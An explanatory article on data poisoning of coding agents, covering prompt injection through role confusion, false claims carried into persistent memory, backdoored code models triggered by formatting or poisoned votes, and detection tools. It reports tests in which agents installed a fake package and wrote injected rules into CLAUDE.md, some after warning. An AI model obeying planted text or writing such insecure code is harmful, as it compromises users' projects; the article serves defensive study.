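# Data poisoning through untrusted text and its effect on coding agents' security judgements

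## How coding agents turn text into security judgements

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code through a program called the harness. The harness gives the model text to read, runs the commands it requests and sets its permissions. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, uses the formula "agent = model + harness".

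The model's information about a project comes only from its training and the text that the harness passes to it. Strangers write much of that text, such as package maintainers, people who answer forum questions and contributors who propose changes. Data poisoning means planting text so that a system that learns from it, retrieves it or stores it will later behave as the attacker wants. In a coding agent, an obvious target is a security judgement, which is a decision about whether code, a package, a source or an action is safe.

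Choosing a library is a security judgement, because the library runs with the same access as the program that imports it. Trusting a download source, approving a code change and deciding where to store a secret such as a password are also security judgements. Agents often make these judgements without stating them. For example, an agent that adds a library to a project has treated that library as safe.

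### One task, from request to finished change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a command that downloads monthly invoices from a supplier's server. Before the request reaches the model, the harness fills part of the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex inserts ahead of the user's message: a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks a command can reach), any instructions from the developer's settings, guidance gathered from several sources, and the current folder and shell. In most harnesses, that guidance includes instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. These files are often stored in the repository, so any contributor whose change is accepted can alter them. Harnesses also load the names and short descriptions of skills, which are packaged sets of instructions for a type of task.

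Some sources of text are much less visible. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traced them through twelve harnesses. In the versions tested, Claude Code copied the five most recent commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to their changes) into the part of the prompt with the highest authority, and Gemini CLI inserted the names of the project's files and folders into its prompt. When a maintainer checks out a stranger's proposed change for review, the stranger's words can therefore reach the model before the agent opens any files.

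The model then either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. A single request can set off hundreds of rounds of this loop, according to Bolin.

In the invoice task, the agent reads the project's source files and their comments. It searches the web for the supplier's documentation and finds a forum answer about login errors. It chooses a library for web requests, installs it, and receives the installer's output and the library's README file. It then runs the new command and reads any error the server returns. Outside text can enter at each of these steps, and opening one file sometimes loads another. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent reads another file in that subfolder.

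By now the agent has chosen a package and perhaps run a setup script from the supplier's site. It has also stored the password for the invoice server, either in a secrets manager or perhaps in the source code. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. A second agent may review theproposal, reading the description, comments and commit messages along with the code. At the end the harness saves a transcript, and the agent may write notes for later sessions.

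Permission systems limit some of the damage, but they vary widely. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex checks commands against written rules, can refer doubtful ones to a second model, and runs them in an operating-system sandbox. OpenCode, an open-source harness, allows nearly everything inside the project folder by default. Pi, also open-source, runs its built-in tools with the user's full permissions. Even the strict systems mostly control which actions an agent can take. If the agent may write to a folder, a permission rule doesn't distinguish an edit that weakens a security setting from any other edit there.

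### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

A language model receives the harness's messages, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. A formatting scheme called the chat template marks where each message starts and which role it has, such as system, user or tool. Developers train models to give some roles priority over others, so that a user's request outranks a sentence in a tool's output.

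Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that modern templates mark roles with special tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so a model could always find a passage's true role by looking back to the last real marker. A very small network could learn that rule, but ordinary training may not teach it, because the wording and format of a passage usually match its role and so work nearly as well as cues.

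Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers or writing style has more influence on which role a model assigns to text. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text inside different role markers so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through the open model gpt-oss-20b. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when markers labelled all of the text as the user's. Higher role confusion scores also corresponded to more successful attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

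This confusion makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Edelman and colleagues planted requests in tool output that imitated the wording and formatting of a user's message. In their simple test environment, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the planted request 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time. They also took a set of malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection, and compared each forged request with the same request from the real user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user asked and 29.7% when the request was forged, so it gave forged requests about as much authority as real ones.

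These tests let the attacker insert any characters, and a well-designed harness would filter some of them. But filters and labels offer only limited protection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not amount to a hard security boundary.

### Orders and false claims

A prompt injection contains an order, but a planted false statement can change what an agent does without one. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two advertisements for airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, and the other promises a 90% refund after three days. If the seller is lying about the refund, the second advertisement can win the sale just as well, and a detector that searches for hidden commands will miss it because it contains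 none.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models as research agents that had to decide whether to pass a planted document on to a user. Across 60 scenarios, the models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. When the agent also received a fact-check and a warning about the source, the rate fell to 10% or less for every model except one. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the task was not coding, so the exact rates matter less here than the finding that evidence from outside the document helped. In practice, an agent has to find that evidence itself.

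Even when text gives an order, its wording may not show whether it is an attack. *Position* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines all 45 injection tasks in AgentDojo and a similar test suite, WASP, and constructs for each a routine situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same action. The attack differs from the legitimate request in its provenance, the record of where the text came from and who wrote it.

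During the invoice task, a coding agent might read the claim that "certificate checks are switched off here because the proxy handles them". When a program opens an encrypted connection, it normally checks that the certificate it receives belongs to the server it meant to reach. Without this check, anyone positioned between the program and the server can pose as the server and read or alter the traffic.

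The claim is plausible because some company networks send traffic through a proxy, which decrypts connections, inspects them and encrypts them again with its own certificate, causing ordinary certificate checks to fail. The usual remedy is to add the proxy's certificate to the list that the program trusts, which leaves the check running. An agent that has just hit a certificate error may instead accept the sentence and disable the check, even though the sentence doesn't show whether this network has such a proxy. The claim is then a belief, but only in the sense that the agent acts on it as if it were true; the word implies nothing about inner experience.

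### Three places where the claim can settle

**Model weights** are the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose many public repositories contain code that turns off certificate checks, with the proxy sentence as a comment. A model trained on them may learn to turn off the checks whenever it writes connection code, even though the word "here" limited the comment's claim to one network. The effect lasts as long as people use that version of the model, and it can return in a successor trained on the same data.

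Nobody can read a claim that a model learned in training directly from its weights. A developer that kept its training data can search it, but a user sees only the code the model produces. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that weights have no equivalent of deleting a row from a database.

**The context window** is the text a model can take into account at one time. An untrusted claim enters it when the agent opens a README or a forum answer. Because the harness resends the accumulated prompt on every round, a sentence read early in a session can still be in the window an hour later. The effect normally ends with the session, because Claude Code, like most harnesses, starts each new session with a fresh window.

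The user can usually inspect this text afterwards. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared five harnesses and found that all of them store session histories. Codex keeps them in plain log files and OpenCode in a small database. However, Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period.

When a long session fills the context window, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may keep a claim but drop its source. According to Bolin, Codex's compaction also includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation and that the user cannot read.

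**Persistent memory** consists of notes kept outside the model and loaded or searched in later sessions. An agent that has finished the invoice task might save a note that the project runs without certificate checks because of the proxy. A month later, an agent working on a payment feature loads that note without the README in its context. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, whereas an injected instruction must be in the context each time it is to work.

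Claude Code keeps such notes until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file, whichever is less. Instruction files last in much the same way, but people usually write them.

Persistent memory is also the easiest of these places to inspect. Claude Code keeps its notes as plain text, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* documentation describes Codex memories as unencrypted files that the user can read and change. Finding the origin of a note is harder, because Claude Code records the note's type and when the agent wrote it, but neither identifies the web page or file behind the claim.

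Harnesses also differ in whether the user reviews a note before it takes effect. Barbaste and colleagues report that Codex uses a background agent to consolidate memories without asking for approval, whereas Gemini CLI puts what it extracts from past sessions into an inbox for the user to accept or reject. However, Codex lets users control which conversations feed its memories, and OpenAI's *Memories* page lists a setting for conversations that drew on external context.

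A claim can move between these places. Li and colleagues give every source of text a scope (one session, one project, or everything the user does) and treat copying a stranger's text into a wider scope as an attack. Across the twelve harnesses, they found 282 sources vulnerable to this or to a related attack that moves text into a more authoritative role. Codex and Gemini CLI have since released versions that mitigate the problem. The proxy sentence could be copied from a README into a project note, and then into a file that applies to all of the user's projects. If the resulting code is made public, it may end up in somebody's training data.

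### Four questions for every case

Attacks on coding agents differ enough that a single measure of severity would mislead. Four questions make them comparable.

- **Who can write the text?** Anyone with an account can post a forum answer or propose a change with a commit message. A project's instruction file normally requires someone with merge rights to accept the edit.
- **What judgement changes?** The answer needs a clean control, the same test run without the planted text. Agents sometimes disable certificate checks with no attacker involved, and only the difference between the two runs belongs to the poisoning.
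- **How long does it last?** It may last one session, or until somebody deletes a note, or for the life of a model.
- **What removes it?** Closing the session is enough for a claim that never left the context window, while a claim in the weights may require retraining or a different model. Memory falls between these, and its repair has received little study: of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 27 describe any mechanism for rolling stored state back. Deleting the note about the proxy also does nothing to the invoice command, which goes on connecting without a certificate check until someone fixes the code.

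## Poisoned training text in code models

A coding agent may write code that opens a connection without checking the certificate if its model learned to do so from training text, even when the agent has an empty memory, a trusted repository and no web access. That text may be years old, and its author may have had no contact with the project.

### How a few samples change the code a model writes

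A language model learns to write code by predicting the next token in its training text. The training program adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next becomes more probable after similar text. The model therefore learns probabilities for what follows when a program is about to open a connection, not a rule such as "always check certificates". A model "prefers" insecure code when the insecure continuation is more probable than the secure one.

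Many programming tasks have both a secure and an insecure solution that work. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) describes poisoned samples that exploit this. The attacker keeps the plain-English description of a task but replaces its secure code with insecure code that does the same job. In the invoice example, the invoices would still arrive and the tests would still pass. Training on each such pair makes the model more likely to write the insecure version for similar requests, and the description contains no unusual wording that a filter could detect.

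Most clean samples do little to counteract this effect, even though they far outnumber the poisoned ones, because they are unrelated to it. A script that sorts a list opens no network connection, so training on it hardly changes the probabilities for certificate checks. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) suggest the same explanation in *LLM Hypnosis* for their results with poisoned user feedback: the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while the clean ones push mostly in unrelated directions.

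A model poisoned in this way writes insecure code for anyone who asks for that task, including the developer's own testers. An attacker can hide this behaviour by tying it to a trigger, a feature of the prompt such as a phrase or a comment. The training set then contains insecure code after prompts with the trigger and secure code after similar prompts without it. The model can predict both only by using the trigger, so training strengthens the link between the trigger and insecure code, while testers whose prompts lack the trigger get normal code.

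Even without a trigger, the poisoning affects only a certain type of task. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Flask, a Python framework for building websites. A clean model completes a page-display function with Flask's rendering call. The poisoned model instead calls the underlying template engine directly, which bypasses Flask's protections and can let an attacker's script run in a visitor's browser. Both versions are valid code, and a casual reader would probably accept either.

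Early attacks poisoned the training data of code completion models. In 2021 Schuster and colleagues used this method to make models recommend an insecure form of encryption. TrojanPuzzle (2024) hid the vulnerable code in docstrings, the explanatory text inside a program, and CodeBreaker (2024) had a language model rewrite the vulnerable code so that scanners would miss it.

### How many documents it takes

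These attacks mostly targeted fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Pretraining, the long first stage, uses text from across the public web, so many more people can contribute to it. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

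Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

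Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens. A poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

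The target behaviour was gibberish, not insecure code. Anthropic explains that the team could measure gibberish directly on a freshly pretrained model, whereas backdoors that produce vulnerable code often need further fine-tuning before anyone can measure them reliably. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a 6.9-billion-parameter model poisoned to switch from English to German, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they poisoned during fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests. For the Llama model, the number of poisoned samples determined the outcome even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples.

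None of these behaviours requires a model to place a particular flaw at the right point in a working program. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to backdooring code, which earlier researchers found harder than producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that the study does not prove 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

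The team also did not test whether the backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this kind of persistence as inconclusive.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic believes this limits attackers more than the number of documents does, since somebody who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer. However, getting documents in may not be very difficult. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that edits to Wikipedia alone could poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. That is more than a thousand times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's training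 data.

### Formatting as a trigger

A secret phrase is an awkward trigger for a coding assistant because the victim has to type it, so *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout of the code instead. Many Python programmers run a formatter, a program that rearranges spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules. The team examined the 100 top Python repositories on GitHub, leaving out those without code or outside contributions, and found that 68% enforce a style on proposed changes. Their main trigger was the default style of a formatter called Yapf, so a developer who uses Yapf supplies the trigger in every prompt without knowing it.

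The attacker in this study fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face as a secure coding assistant, rather than inserting samples into someone else's training data. The fine-tuning used between 13,638 and 32,706 samples for each type of flaw. The study therefore shows how well a hidden trigger can work when the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, but it provides little evidence about how few samples would be enough.

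The team built the samples by having a code model write Python scripts and sorting them into vulnerable and secure ones with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known flaws. They then made matched pairs in which vulnerable completions followed Yapf-formatted code and secure completions followed code in other layouts. Before this step, they trained the model on more than 100,000 real scripts in five styles to teach it to tell the styles apart. Without this training, the attack still worked, but succeeded slightly less often and produced more insecure code when the trigger was absent.

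The main test had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fill in a missing function in real scripts chosen for that type of task. The table shows the percentage of completions that contained the flaw.

| Flaw | Original model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, Yapf style | Poisoned model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 3.4 | 90.9 | 5.8 |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 3.5 | 64.8 | 5.4 |
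| Operating-system command injection | 0.0 | 80.9 | 3.6 |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a visitor's browser) | 0.3 | 95.2 | 9.5 |
| SQL injection (smuggling commands into a database query) | 4.2 | 35.3 | 1.1 |

The original model is the clean control, and it rules out Yapf formatting alone as the cause of the insecure code. Tran and colleagues attribute the weaker result for SQL injection to Qwen's alignment training. They also poisoned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in which the trigger raised the rate of vulnerable code by an average of 60 and 62.4 percentage points, respectively.

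The poisoned models are easier to detect than the paper suggests. Its abstract puts the input-validation model's loss of ordinary coding ability at less than 5%, but in the results its score fell from 85.4 to 80.0 on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and from 90.5 to 83.6 on MBPP, a similar test. The SQL-injection model fell to 73.8 on HumanEval. A user who compared a poisoned model with the original might well notice a drop of that size, though many people who download a model never make the comparison.

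Most of the defences failed. Adding an instruction to avoid the flaw changed the success rates by less than half a percentage point. Further fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts, tested on a smaller model, left the input-validation attack's success rate at 97.8% and reduced the SQL-injection attack's from 72.4% to 60.2%. With BEEAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated triggers, the rates were 93.4% and 57.8%. SVEN cut the success rate to about 20%, mainly because nearly half of the resulting code no longer compiled. Changing parts of the code's layout weakened the attack somewhat, but the team restored much of its strength by also training on altered styles.

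Checking the finished code is more promising than these results imply. Tran and colleagues report that the attack still works against one automatic code filter, CodeShield. But they counted an attack as successful only when CodeQL found the flaw, so a project that ran the same CodeQL checks on its new code would also find it. CodeBreaker's disguised code would be harder to catch this way.

### Votes instead of documents

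*LLM Hypnosis* examines how an attacker can poison a model through user feedback, without planting any documents. Many chatbots let users vote an answer up or down, and providers periodically train their models on those votes. The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote, but cannot edit the model's answers or add text to the training set directly.

A well-behaved model rarely gives the insecure answer that the attacker wants to reward, so the attacker asks it to choose at random between a secure answer and an insecure one, then upvotes the insecure answer when it appears. The random choice also helps the training, because a vote would have little left to reinforce if the model already gave the insecure answer every time. When the provider later trains on the votes, the model also becomes more likely to give insecure answers to ordinary requests that don't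 ask for a random choice.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback records and used them to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. They poisoned 10% of the 2,000 training examples. In the coding test, the attack promoted Python code that turns off certificate checks when a program connects to a sensitive service, the same flaw as in the invoice example. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

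The multiple-choice result is weak evidence for the paper's claim that the model systematically prefers the insecure pattern. Each question had only two options, so 53% is close to chance. The result does show that the model lost most of its preference for the secure version. The 60% rate is more worrying, because those tests didn't offer the model an insecure option.

Planting new facts was much harder. The attack made the model choose a false description of an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%, but in open-ended answers the model reverted to its earlier answers. The false description appeared in 16% of open-ended answers only when the team used 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behaviour the model already knows is easier than replacing its knowledge. Turning off certificate checks is a behaviour the model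 already knows, because public code contains many examples of it.

As in the study of 250 documents, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, a model trained on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poison. The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate for the invented animal reached only 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended ones.

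The team did not attack a commercial feedback system, and such systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot test. With GPT-5, they tested the first step of the attack but not the training. The model followed the request to choose at random and gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time. A provider could also look for accounts that repeatedly ask for random choices and reward the same answer, although the study did not test this defence.

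### Searching the training data

Improta tested how well a developer can find poisoned training samples when the poison has no trigger. She fine-tuned three small code models on about 1,200 samples, with up to 20% replaced by insecure versions, and then tried to identify the replacements.

Two of the methods examine the trained model's internal representation of each sample, assuming that poisoned samples will look different from clean ones. Without a trigger, the poisoned samples barely differed. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the two methods' best F1 scores were 0.34 and 0.40. (F1 combines the share of poisoned samples found with the share of flagged samples that are actually poisoned, and a perfect score is 1.) Real attacks can work with less than 3% of the data poisoned, so the test made detection easier than it would be in practice.

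Semgrep, a tool that scans code for insecure patterns, did better. With 60 poisoned samples in the data, it found 35 but also wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Deleting everything it flagged would therefore remove more clean samples than poisoned ones and leave 25 poisoned samples in the training data. The three models are old and small by current standards, but this doesn't affect Semgrep's result because it scans only the data.

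Newer language models may be better filters. Yan and colleagues tested several on 300 samples of vulnerable code that GPT-4 had disguised, half to evade scanning tools and half to evade GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 identified 36% of the first group and 12% of the second, while GPT-5 mini identified about 95% of both. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test did not measure how often GPT-5 mini would flag clean code by mistake.

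To use any of these methods, the auditor must have the training data. The scanning tools also require the auditor to have a good idea of what insecure code looks like. This is realistic for disabled certificate checks, a well-known flaw, but less so for a false claim about how one company's network works.

### Scanning a finished model

Most people who rely on a coding agent do not have its training data or weights. Yan and colleagues designed CodeScan, a scanner for these users that needs only to send the model prompts and read its answers.

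The auditor first names a type of flaw and collects harmless code fragments that would normally lead to a secure completion. In the tests, 20 fragments were enough for each flaw. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of every fragment, lets the model continue, and repeats this with other tokens. This can reveal poisoning because a poisoned model has learned the insecure pattern as a sequence, so it tends to complete the pattern when given the first token, even without the trigger.

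The continuations rarely match word for word, because each fragment uses its own file names and variables. CodeScan therefore replaces these details with placeholders and compares the structure of the code line by line. If many continuations share a structure, a language model checks whether it contains the named flaw. This check is needed because harmless code is repetitive too. For example, a model that starts a list of months will nearly always finish it the same way.

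The team tested CodeScan on 117 models. The tests covered cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and servers that accept connections from any network. On the models with about 7 billion parameters, its F1 score averaged about 0.98. It also raised false alarms on two of the 27 clean models (7.41%). BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, flagged about 70% of the clean models and missed many of the poisoned ones.

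An attacker who knows about CodeScan could try to evade it by using very little poison. This failed in the team's tests because CodeScan could recover the insecure pattern even when there was too little poison for the attack to work reliably. Another evasion, teaching one model three differently written versions of the same flaw, partly worked. CodeScan missed one of the two more heavily disguised versions but found the other two. However, both of the heavily disguised versions rarely appeared, even with the trigger present.

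The auditor does not need to know the trigger, but must guess the type of flaw and the kind of task in which it would appear. A scan for disabled certificate checks would not reveal that a model tends to choose a malicious package. The triggers in these tests were comments and pieces of code, so the tests do not show whether CodeScan would detect a model that reacts to formatting. A positive result also does not establish that an attacker planted the flaw, because CodeScan could flag a model that learned the same insecure pattern from careless programmers' code.

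### Looking for a belief inside the model

With access to the weights, an auditor can test a claim more directly. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measure a model's belief by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct answer and a false one:

belief score = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A positive score means the model favours the correct answer, and a negative score means it favours the false one. For example, an auditor could ask whether a library checks certificates by default and compare the scores for "yes" and "no".

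Churina and colleagues continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-established facts, such as the name of the object hockey players hit. They varied the share of texts that gave a false answer. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% in every model. The shift often came suddenly after a long period with little change, so an auditor who tests a model only occasionally could miss when it happens.

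The team also traced where in the network the false answer replaced the correct one. A model processes text through a series of layers, and in the 3-billion-parameter model the change was concentrated in layers 29 to 36. Copying the internal state of a clean model into the corresponding layer of the poisoned one restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. This was less effective when the false belief was stronger.

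An auditor must already have the question, the correct answer and the false alternative to calculate the score. The repair also needs a copy of the model from before the poisoning. The additional training used only texts about the tested facts, which made the experiment more severe than a real update, where such texts would be mixed with much other material. The experiment tested general knowledge, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for claims about security.

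Asking the model to justify its answer is a poor substitute, because early in the poisoning, Churina and colleagues' models defended false answers with coherent explanations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this resistance in more detail in *Believe It or Not*. To find out whether researchers could deliberately change what a model believes, for example to make it safer, they compared several methods.

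One method stated the false claim in the prompt. Another fine-tuned the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the claim as true, along with the same number of ordinary web pages. With both methods, the false claim affected practical tasks in Llama 3.3 70B. A model that had learned a false baking temperature could use it in code for a smart oven. When another model generated arguments against the claim, the fine-tuned models usually still produced responses defending it, whereas the prompted models often stopped. Telling the fine-tuned models that their training had included something false made only a small difference. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning did not consistently help.

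Slocum and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using the models' internal activations. The probe mostly classified the planted false claims as true, except for the most absurd ones.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 planted false facts and 20 planted true ones. The team trained each probe on labelled examples from all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. The probes exposed most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's original training and three of five about earlier events. Where a probe succeeded, it may have detected a side effect of the generated documents, such as their unusually frequent expressions of surprise.

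To use such a probe, an auditor needs the model's activations and a specific claim to test. Unlike someone reading an agent's stored notes, the auditor has to think of the false claim first. The stricter version of the probe also requires other planted facts whose truth is already known, which the researchers had only because they had planted them. An attacker would choose a plausible claim, such as "the proxy handles certificate checks", which is closer to the invented news events that the probes missed than to the absurd physics they detected.

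## Documentation and forum answers that agents look up

A model's training text ends at some date, so a coding agent has to look up any library or service that changed afterwards. In *Context for Coding Agents*, machine learning researcher Andrew Ng describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for code that calls one of OpenAI's newer models. The code used an outdated interface, although the one OpenAI recommends had been out for a year. To fix this, Ng and Rohit Prsad built Context Hub, a free service that gives agents current documentation.

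A poisoned page can also affect the next agent that fetches it, whereas text planted in training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it.

### From a contributor's edit to a project's files

Anyone can write for Context Hub. Contributors submit documents as pull requests, according to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* reproduces, and the service distributes the ones a maintainer merges. An agent that needs a payment service's documentation, for example, requests it with a command or through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents in a standard format. The text enters the context window as a tool result, and the agent writes code from it. With one maintainer's approval, a stranger's edit can therefore reach the projects of everyone whose agent requests that document.

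Mickey Shmueli tested this route in March 2026 and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. Shmueli runs LAP, an open-source competitor to Context Hub that generates documentation from official specifications and accepts no community text, and discloses this competing interest in the write-up. A script counted the results by searching for exact names, which left little room for bias in the counting, but there was more room for it in the design of the test.

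Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. The installation commands and code examples in each guide used a package that did not exist. Each guide also included an instruction for the agent to add a rule to the project's CLAUDE.md file requiring that package. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy of Context Hub, so no poisoned text reached the public service.

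Claude Code then set up a project from each guide in an isolated container, and a script reset the project folder between runs. The test covered three sizes of Claude model at four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons before it acts. Each combination ran ten times per guide, for a total of 240 runs. The table shows the number out of 40 for each model size and guide.

| Model and guide | Added the fake package | Added the rule to CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
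|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Plaid | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Haiku, Stripe | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| Sonnet, Plaid | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| Sonnet, Stripe | 14 | 23 | 19 |
| Opus, Plaid | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Opus, Stripe | 0 | 15 | 9 |

Haiku, the smallest model, added the package every time and never mentioned anything suspicious. In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package and added it anyway. Opus never added the package to the code or the list of dependencies, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it wrote the rule into CLAUDE.md. Shmueli suggests that the fake package seemed more plausible beside a well-known service such as Stripe, but the two guides also differed in structure, so the test can't confirm this.

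More reasoning mostly helped Sonnet. It added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels and in 11 of 40 at the two higher ones, and its changes to CLAUDE.md fell from 28 to 18. Warnings rose from 15 to 23 of 40 runs for Sonnet and from 12 to 27 for Opus. However, Opus changed CLAUDE.md more often in the Stripe runs, from 5 of 20 at the lower levels to 10 of 20 at the higher ones. These are small samples.

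The write-up reports no control run with clean documentation. This hardly matters for the package, since an agent is very unlikely to invent the exact name of a nonexistent package. The system prompt is a bigger problem, because it told the agent to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation. Many users wouldn't give these instructions, and the test doesn't show how often an agent would add the package without them.

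A developer who installs the project's listed dependencies would run the attacker's code if the attacker had registered the package name by then. The rule in CLAUDE.md could last longer and spread to every agent that later works on the project. Agents wrote the rule during the test, but the script reset the folder after every run, so the test did not show whether a later agent would obey it. Shmueli nevertheless marks the spread to later agents as proven. Removing the poison would mean correcting the guide, the dependency list, the code and CLAUDE.md.

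It is uncertain how easily an attacker could get a poisoned guide accepted. According to The Register, maintainers had merged 58 of the project's 97 closed pull requests, but that figure covers contributions in general. Shmueli never submitted a poisoned guide, so it is unknown whether a reviewer would have caught one. Shmueli found that documentation changes often merged within hours, while proposed security fixes, including one for checking the integrity of content, waited without review. According to SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, Shmueli saw no sign of automated scanning in the repository but could not rule out internal checks. Shmueli also writes that the project had no security policy file, which is doubtful because Ecosyste.ms lists one in a snapshot from 20 March 2026, the first day of the test.

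Context7, a more established documentation service than Context Hub, had the same weakness. It let library maintainers attach instructions for AI assistants, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the service passed these on exactly as submitted. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists stolen credentials and deleted files as possible results of a routine request for documentation. Context7's operator, Upstash, released a fix in February 2026 that filters the instructions. SC Media reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

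Shmueli proposes that Context Hub scan submissions for unverified package names and require proof of domain ownership from anyone who labels a document "official". At the time, contributors could apply that label themselves. Checking only that a package exists would have caught the fake ones in the test, but not a package that an attacker had registered.

### Why an example can work where an order fails

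Developers publish code examples for readers to copy. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) exploited this habit by hiding harmful operations in the code examples and configuration templates of skills. When a user gives the agent a matching task, the agent may adapt the example, including the harmful lines, and run the result.

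Two features of language models make this possible. They tend to continue patterns in their context, which is also why a good example helps an agent write correct code. Their safety training teaches them to refuse requests that look harmful, but a line in a setup template that adds a package source looks like routine configuration, so the agent has no cue to refuse it. Qu and colleagues also disguised the harmful operations as routine work such as security audits or usage reporting, and used server names that looked internal.

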